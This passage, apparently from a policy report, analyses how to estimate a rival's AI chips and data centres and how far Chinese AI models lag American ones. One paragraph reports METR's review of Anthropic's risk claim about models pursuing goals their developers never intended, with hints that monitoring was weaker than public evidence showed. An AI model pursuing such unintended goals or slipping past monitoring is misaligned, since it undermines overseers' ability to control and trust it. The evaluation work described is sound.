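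Overhead photographs don't show which chips a building contains. Unless the company has disclosed this, Epoch AI assumes the building contains whatever chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and divides by the speed of an H100.

### A worked example in Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, last updated in September 2026, covers a Google site in Nebraska with three working buildings. It estimates 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100e. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long used in training. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site could carry out

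199,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about a hundred times what the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would need. It assumes that every chip on the site works on one training run. Other assumptions matter as much:

| Change to one assumption | Possible training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| IT power is half the estimate | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| IT power is twice the estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
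| Chips calculate at 8-bit precision, with the same utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Building 3 has the same chips as Building 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Building 3 has not opened | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

If the power estimate is off by a factor of two, the estimate of computing capacity will be too. Product specifications allow an error that large, although Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values available for comparison. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same values, so the predictions will probably be somewhat less accurate for a new site.

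Omaha also shows that cooling capacity can be well above what the chips use. For one building there, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Yet it estimates only 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings. Presumably much of the cooling is spare or meant for later. An analyst who assumed that the chips used all the cooling capacity would have arrived at an estimate more than twice as high.

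The type of chip matters even more. Buildings 1 and 3 have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of Building 1 at about 40,000 H100e and that of Building 3 at about 111,000, because Google had much better chips by 2026. The most recent detailed photograph dates from May 2026, when workers were still finishing Building 3. Epoch AI estimated that the building opened at the end of June. More than half of the site's estimated computing capacity therefore depends on inferences about when Building 3 opened and which chip it uses.

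The entry's $9 billion cost estimate can't be used to check any of this, because Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks this as speculative.

### What satellite studies have established

Satellite images are most useful for testing claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. The company announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was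 only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". However, the company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was promising only an "initial project phase" by December 2026.

The same study looks at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there by April 2025, although xAI's permits covered 15. Satellite images also showed a third substation about the size of one that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed that it would supply about that much. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published 300 MW but is too wide to be a strong check on it. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's data, so this was not an independent test of the method.

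Misidentifying the equipment can ruin an estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts of power. Its staff realized this was wrong because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much, but they might not have noticed an error of 50 percent. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, so an observer who relies on visible cooling could miss it.

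The method also works in China, though fewer documents are available to support it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100e at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. That is 72 percent of Omaha's power but only 41 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Epoch's staff judged that buildings were operating because the images showed parked cars, water vapour above the towers, and coloured smears on the fans, which suggest that the blades were turning. They also lowered their estimates because of a report that only about 76 percent of the area's racks were occupied.

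Thermal images could provide better evidence of activity. SatVu (2025), a thermal imaging company, released one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas that shows details down to 3.5 metres. According to SatVu, the heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active. That would help an analyst tell a finished building from a working one. But SatVu was advertising its own product, and an analyst could not have learned from the heat alone that the computing had nothing to do with AI. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging of AI sites as a subject for future research.

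### How much of the world's AI compute has been located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, which meant Epoch AI had located 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Claims that 15 percent is located and that 15 percent is hidden are both in circulation, and both appear to come from this report. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) correctly repeated the figure as the located share in July 2026, but by then it was out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten applied it to a newer total of 20.2 million H100e, of which 2.5 million is only 12 percent, and Epoch AI was meanwhile adding sites.

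By September 2026 Epoch AI had reached an estimated 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Its current estimate of the share, from 3 December, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Epoch AI calculates its coverage figure by dividing the number of chips at sites it has found by the number it thinks manufacturers have sold. An analyst can't use this figure to calculate the chance of missing a site because it doesn't measure the share of territory searched, as the coverage figure in the 1961 missile search did.

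*Hidden capacity* means AI chips or data centres that an observer has not located or that a party has not declared. By this definition, more than half of the world's AI compute was hidden from Epoch AI, though probably few owners were trying to conceal it. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises large ones, but many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, based on a single study, that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 equivalents. Treaty inspectors looking for undeclared sites would face the same limit.

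The worldwide figure is misleading for judging China, because only three of the 86 sites are Chinese (Globaia, *The Build-out*). US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, but they treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned sites.

### Counting China's chips

Since satellites have found so few Chinese sites, most estimates of China's capacity start from the supply of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from 2026 by Aqib Zakaria, adds up four sources:

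| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented overseas | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers publish accounts. Companies that make China's own chips also report sales, though outsiders know less about how well the chips perform. Estimates of smuggled and rented chips depend much more on guesswork.

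Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It makes separate estimates from the export side and the Chinese side of the trade. On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and scales it up for cases that never came to light, which gives 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by their probable sales and gets 700,000.

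The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at 80 percent detection and two million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess of about 25 percent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

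Customs records can be cross-checked because the importing and exporting countries both record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia, though it could have other explanations.

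The smuggling estimates agree partly because they share methods. ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of dealers. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of a single alleged scheme, in which employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. If the earlier figure had properly allowed for undetected smuggling, one discovery should not have changed it so much.

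Rented capacity is even less certain. Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres over the internet, which American rules generally permit, and nobody publishes a total. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimated about 670,000 H100e, starting from the roughly nine million available to rent worldwide. That estimate is within ChinaTalk's range but a third below its median.

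It is also unclear how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays make them unsuitable for large training runs. This seems doubtful, because the chips in a training run have to be close to one another but can be far from the engineers. Chinese rules on sending data abroad are a more likely obstacle, as a reader of the article replied.

A companion ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. The two writers compared results only after finishing, but the second describes his method as less precise and accepts that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. With margins of error this wide, such close agreement is mostly luck, though it does make a total such as half a million or ten million less likely.

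Another reader cited an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit. ChinaTalk's three domestic categories add up to about 1.8 million. The official figure is either close to this outside estimate or less than half of it, depending on the precision, which the quoted figure doesn't specify.

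### Huawei's output in 2026

Most of the chips in ChinaTalk's count had reached their users by the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million. Huawei's total is about a quarter of Nvidia's, but its chips are much weaker. Measured in H100e, Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's share of Nvidia's total is therefore less than 4 percent, or at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. A government that compared only the number of chips would greatly overestimate Huawei's computing capacity relative to Nvidia's.

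Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from the supply of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that each advanced chip combines with processors. Few companies can make HBM, and American rules bar the leading suppliers from selling it to China. Epoch AI adds up the memory from each supply channel, including old stocks and smuggled parts, and calculates how many chips it would complete. Counting only processors would give a much higher figure. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis calculates that China's main chip factory could produce tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it made nothing else.

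The lower figure is more plausible, since a processor is of little use without memory. But Huawei may have a source of memory that analysts have missed, as they once missed a Soviet source of uranium. Epoch AI attributes the memory in about 240,000 of the 2026 chips to two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without disclosing who makes it. Unless Huawei has an unidentified supplier, it will complete fewer chips than Epoch AI expects. New teardowns of Huawei's chips would help settle the question. An earlier one found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

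### How export controls distort the count

Export controls push chips out of the sales channels where analysts can count them. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American rules, and Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Analysts could estimate those sales from company accounts, but the accounts don't include the more than $1 billion of AI chips that, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought into China over the next three months.

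The usual unit, H100e, is also a poor measure of the H20. American rules limited how fast the chip can do arithmetic, so 1.5 million H20s amount to only about 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory very quickly, which matters more when a model is answering users' questions, and it may be better than an H100 for that work. China's stock of H20s can therefore look small as capacity for training models but much larger as capacity for serving users.

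Forecasts are even more sensitive to changes in policy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled chips in. Most of that advantage would disappear if it allowed sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, the B30A. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that exporting three million of another Nvidia chip, the H200, in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

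In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according to Forkast. In October, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported that Nvidia had since begun shipping small batches, which made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. An analyst who had counted the approved sales as chips in China would have greatly overestimated the number there, because the purchases also needed Beijing's approval.

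### What each side can learn from public records

American capacity is much easier to study. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which all publish accounts, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership infers their chip purchases from their equipment spending, analysts' estimates and Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers. A Chinese analyst can read all of these sources, along with county permits, utility announcements and tax agreements, and then check a particular site with commercial satellite images.

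An American analyst studying China has the same images but fewer documents: company announcements, tenders, occasional notices from local governments, and the prospectuses of Chinese chip makers preparing to sell shares. Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's customs-based count, about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is about 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, but more than a third of that capacity is rented and located in other countries. The customs figures give the United States a lead of about seven to one, which is probably growing,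 since Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds everything the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

These figures are less independent than the number of publications suggests. ChinaTalk, the Federal Reserve's staff, and Koopmanschap and Barten all use Epoch AI's data, so a mistake in that data would carry over into their figures.

The United States could reduce the largest uncertainty without gathering more information inside China. Some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in data centres run by American firms, which know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies based in China, and none would answer. If the law required providers to report these customers, Washington would learn more about this part of China's capacity than it can from satellites.

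### Training, serving customers or idle

An analyst who has counted a rival's chips still doesn't know whether they are training models or answering users' requests. Heat and turning fans can help tell a working building from an idle one, but both uses take a lot of electricity and produce the same kind of heat. The chip's design sometimes provides a hint, though Google's chips at Omaha could be doing either. Huawei optimised the 950PR, which makes up half its expected output for 2026, for one stage of answering users' requests, so a building full of them is probably not used mainly for training.

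Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show who is using them. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the terms for any one building are often secret. If Google used a tenth of its Omaha capacity for a 90-day training run and the rest to serve customers, the run would total about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the 6 × 10²⁶ possible with the whole site, but the cooling towers and substation would look the same.

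## Judging what a rival's AI models can do

Analysts have to test a rival's models to find out what it has achieved with its chips. This is in one way easier than judging a Soviet missile, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and an American agency can download a new model and run it on its own machines. But estimates of how far Chinese models lagged in 2026 run from about one month to more than eight, and they all leave out anything a company hasn't released.

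### Giving both sides' models the same test

Analysts compare models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, then the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, against models from the American companies OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude Opus). CAISI (2026) committed itself to nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and it controlled the supporting software and the amount of text each model could use on a task. Six of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

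| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
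| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |

A *held-out* benchmark is one whose questions the tester keeps private. Published test questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, which makes the model look more capable than it is. V4 was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench but only 7 behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software skill. This difference would fit with DeepSeek having tuned V4 to public tests. However, V4 was 39 points behind on the hacking exercises, which are also public, so the difference may also be partly because harder tests leave more room for models' scores to differ.

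Chinese models don't always do worse when a test's questions are kept private. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543 on a fully private test of office work, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,574.

A developer's own results are weaker evidence, because the developer picks the tests. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Moonshot published 35 test results for K3, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that the list included no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry and hardly any serious mathematics.

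The tester can also make a rival's model look worse than it is by setting it up badly. To guard against this, CAISI first checks that it can reproduce one or two of the developer's published scores. When CAISI tested another leading Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used a prompt that the developer recommended for mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

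CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that they wouldn't refuse hacking tasks. An analyst in Beijing can use only the public versions, which refuse some of these tasks, and could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

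p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Software finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales capability so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

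To turn a score into a lag, an analyst asks how long ago the best American model reached the score that the Chinese model has now. Epoch AI publishes the data needed for this in its Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its figures from September 2026 place Kimi K3 between two American models:

| Model | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
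| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to score higher than K3, and it came out 133 days before K3, so K3 was at least 4.4 months behind. GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly lower, came out 161 days before K3, so K3 was at most 5.3 months behind. The lag can also be estimated from the straight line that Epoch AI fits to successive record scores, which reaches K3's score on about 10 February and gives a lag of 5.1 months.

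These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, the first American model to score higher was GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag was 7.1 months. If the true score is at the top, the lag was 2.8 months.

A lag can also change a lot when the score barely does. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 and was 8.5 months behind, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days earlier, scored 151.0 and was only 5 months behind. The difference in score is well within the margin of error. But the best American score hardly moved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November, so a Chinese model just below that plateau looks more than three months further behind than one just above it.

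All these lags are backward-looking. A government that wants to know how long its lead will last needs the forward lag, the time until the rival reaches today's best. From the trends in July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. That is about twice K3's backward lag, but the forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same rate.

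### Why published lags differ

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes its own estimates from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The table lists them alongside the other estimates. For Epoch AI's index, the lag is counted from the first American model with a higher score, except for K3, where the table gives the full range calculated above.

| Chinese model | Source of scores | Subject | Lag in months |
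|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 |
| | Epoch AI | General | 8.5 |
| | UK AISI | Hacking | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| | Epoch AI | General | 6.9 |
| | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI | General | 4.4–5.3 |
| | Artificial Analysis, as calculated by scaling01 | Mostly agents and coding | 1.2–1.6 |

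Sources that measure the same thing mostly agree. CAISI's estimates of the overall lag are within a month of those from the data of Epoch AI, which is independent of the government. This matters because The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, which is certainly possible for a government tester. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since the two use similar statistics and some of the same public benchmarks.

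Most of the disagreement comes from which subjects are tested. K3 ranked first on a test of building web pages, with a score of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90 percent. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, so K3 was bound to look better there than on an index with more mathematics. Artificial Analysis's index may well be the more useful one for a buyer of office software, but it is a poor guide to whether a rival could automate mathematics or attack a network.

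The American and British institutes tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark of writing attacks on a web browser's software. In 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

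The institutes described this as preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Publishing quickly also leaves less time for testing and checking. CAISI took 36 days to publish its evaluation of Moonshot's earlier K2 Thinking and about three weeks for GLM-5.2. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is probably enough to run a few automated benchmarks, but a mistake in setting up the model would be much harder to catch in that time.

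CAISI's earlier reports gave scores but no overall estimate of how far behind the models were. In late 2025, CAISI compared K2 Thinking with GPT-5. K2 Thinking solved 56 percent of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks and 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 63 percent and 74 percent. CAISI's first report, in September 2025, found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance, but by April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

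The smallest published gaps are differences in score, which people often confuse with lags in time. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China 3 percent behind in October 2026, a record low. The figure came from LiveBench, a public benchmark on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Caixin Global (2026) reports a similar gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. These percentages depend on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition but scored little more than half as much on PortBench.

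Seven weeks after the record low, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described Chinese developers as slipping. The best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its methods, so some of the drop came from the new test. The article also cited an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Since 2023, the gap for Chinese models has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

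Some estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is not a measure of China's lag, because American companies also publish weights and some of China's best models are closed. Readers can easily confuse the two because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

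### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of warning

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its intermediate steps at length before it answers. A week later, American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry.

Very little about R1 was secret. OpenAI had shown the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek let the public try a preview of R1 that November. On 26 December DeepSeek published the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1, and a detailed technical report. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had described a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in a paper in summer 2024. An analyst who followed the company had two months' warning of a Chinese reasoning model and nearly four weeks with the underlying model before R1's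 release. Public evidence can't show whether intelligence agencies had told officials any of this, but investors and many politicians had plainly not noticed or not understood it.

By Epoch AI's index, R1 was between one and four months behind OpenAI. It scored above the two models OpenAI had released in September 2024 and below the one from that December. That was close for a Chinese model, so some surprise was reasonable. R1 was also weaker outside the mathematics, coding and knowledge tests that made it famous. When CAISI later included it in a comparison, R1 scored 87.5 percent on a knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8, but solved only 17 percent of the hacking exercises, compared with GPT-5's 74. GPT-5 was almost seven months newer, so the gap in hacking overstates R1's weakness at the time of its release.

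The bigger misunderstanding was about money. Many people took away that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million. The number comes from the V3 report:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million.

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" estimated what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. The report said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the further training that turned V3 into R1, salaries, and the purchase of the chips.

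The figure was believable for what it covered, and anyone could check it. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion fragments. The usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, a normal rate for chips of that type. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with American companies' whole budgets.

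Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 caused a second surprise. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which was within the range of past gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that its preliminary score fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. Officials who followed the trend could have expected a model this strong, but those who remembered only the average lag would have expected a weaker one.

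### Getting more from less computing

R1 also showed that a model's ability depends only loosely on the computing used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. R1 scored about 13 points higher with about a fifth of the computing, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress at the recent American rate.

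The computing needed for a given ability falls mainly because algorithms improve. Researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer operations, and much of what they learn spreads through papers, published weights and people changing jobs. If the computing needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and a rival could reach that level with chips it already owns. The number of chips still limits how much a rival can train, but analysts have to keep raising their estimate of what that training could produce. In theory, a site the size of Google's in Omaha could repeat R1's training about 150 times in 90 days.

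Chips still matter, because the side with more of them can use the same algorithms, run more experiments and serve more customers. But an analyst who infers from a small number of chips that a rival's model is weak is likely to miss something, as did the analysts who inferred from a shortage of uranium that the Soviet bomb would come late.

*Distillation* makes chip counts an even less reliable guide to what a developer's model can do. The developer sends many questions to a rival's stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Either way, the developer benefits from computing that the rival paid for, which a count of the developer's own chips won't include.

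On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had deliberately and aggressively distilled advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, and it is unclear how much it helps. Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, scaling01 found. Distillation might explain this, but catching up is also generally easier than leading, and developers may have been training for the tests in that index.

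The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at coding. The public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so anyone training a model on their answers would collect few good examples. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain K3's weaknesses, because K3 was also far behind in advanced mathematics, and American models answer mathematics questions freely.

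The source of a rival's ability matters for predicting what it will do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can produce from its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Two rivals can both be six months behind even if only one depends heavily on copying. If the leader stopped releasing models, that rival would slow down and the other might not.

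Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, while the United States was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. If the gap widens to nine months, as Tom's Hardware suggests it might, nobody will be able to tell from the lag alone which measure was responsible.

### Models that stay inside the company

Every lag calculated so far uses release dates, and a company can use a model for months before releasing it. If American developers hold their models back for *a* months on average and Chinese developers for *c* months, then

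true lag = measured lag + a − c.

Suppose the measured lag is 4.4 months, but American companies hold models back for three months and Chinese companies for one. The true lag is then 6.4 months. If Chinese companies hold models back longer than American companies do, the true lag is shorter than the measured one.

Outsiders can rarely find these numbers. One exception is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which employees could use from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, although that may have been an earlier version. Anthropic launched it on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after employees got access. scaling01 also thought American companies were doing more safety testing than Chinese ones, which would make *a* larger than *c*. Nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek seems to have a good figure for *c*.

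A company's released models can understate its lead, as OpenAI showed. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It withdrew the three the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A rival who had tested only OpenAI's public models until then would have been judging the company by weaker models than the one it had.

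The manuscripts were a display, and OpenAI chose what to show, but other people could check the mathematics. That made them more like a tracked missile flight than Khrushchev's boast about mass production. The Xena Project, which works on such proofs, counted about 45 percent that came with proof code a computer can verify. The manuscripts didn't show how long OpenAI had had the model, what it had cost or how good it was at anything else. They also didn't show how far ahead OpenAI was, since a Chinese company might have had an unreleased model too.

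A company's private evidence can also make it look worse. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals their developers never intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival government would mostly be judging capability rather than safety, but it would face the same difficulty, because without the cooperation Anthropic gave METR it would have to rely on the public version.

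### Papers, people, purchases and spies

When analysts can't test a model, they go back to older kinds of sources, such as research papers. DeepSeek's papers were the best warning of R1, but a company may stop publishing once it decides a method is too valuable to share.

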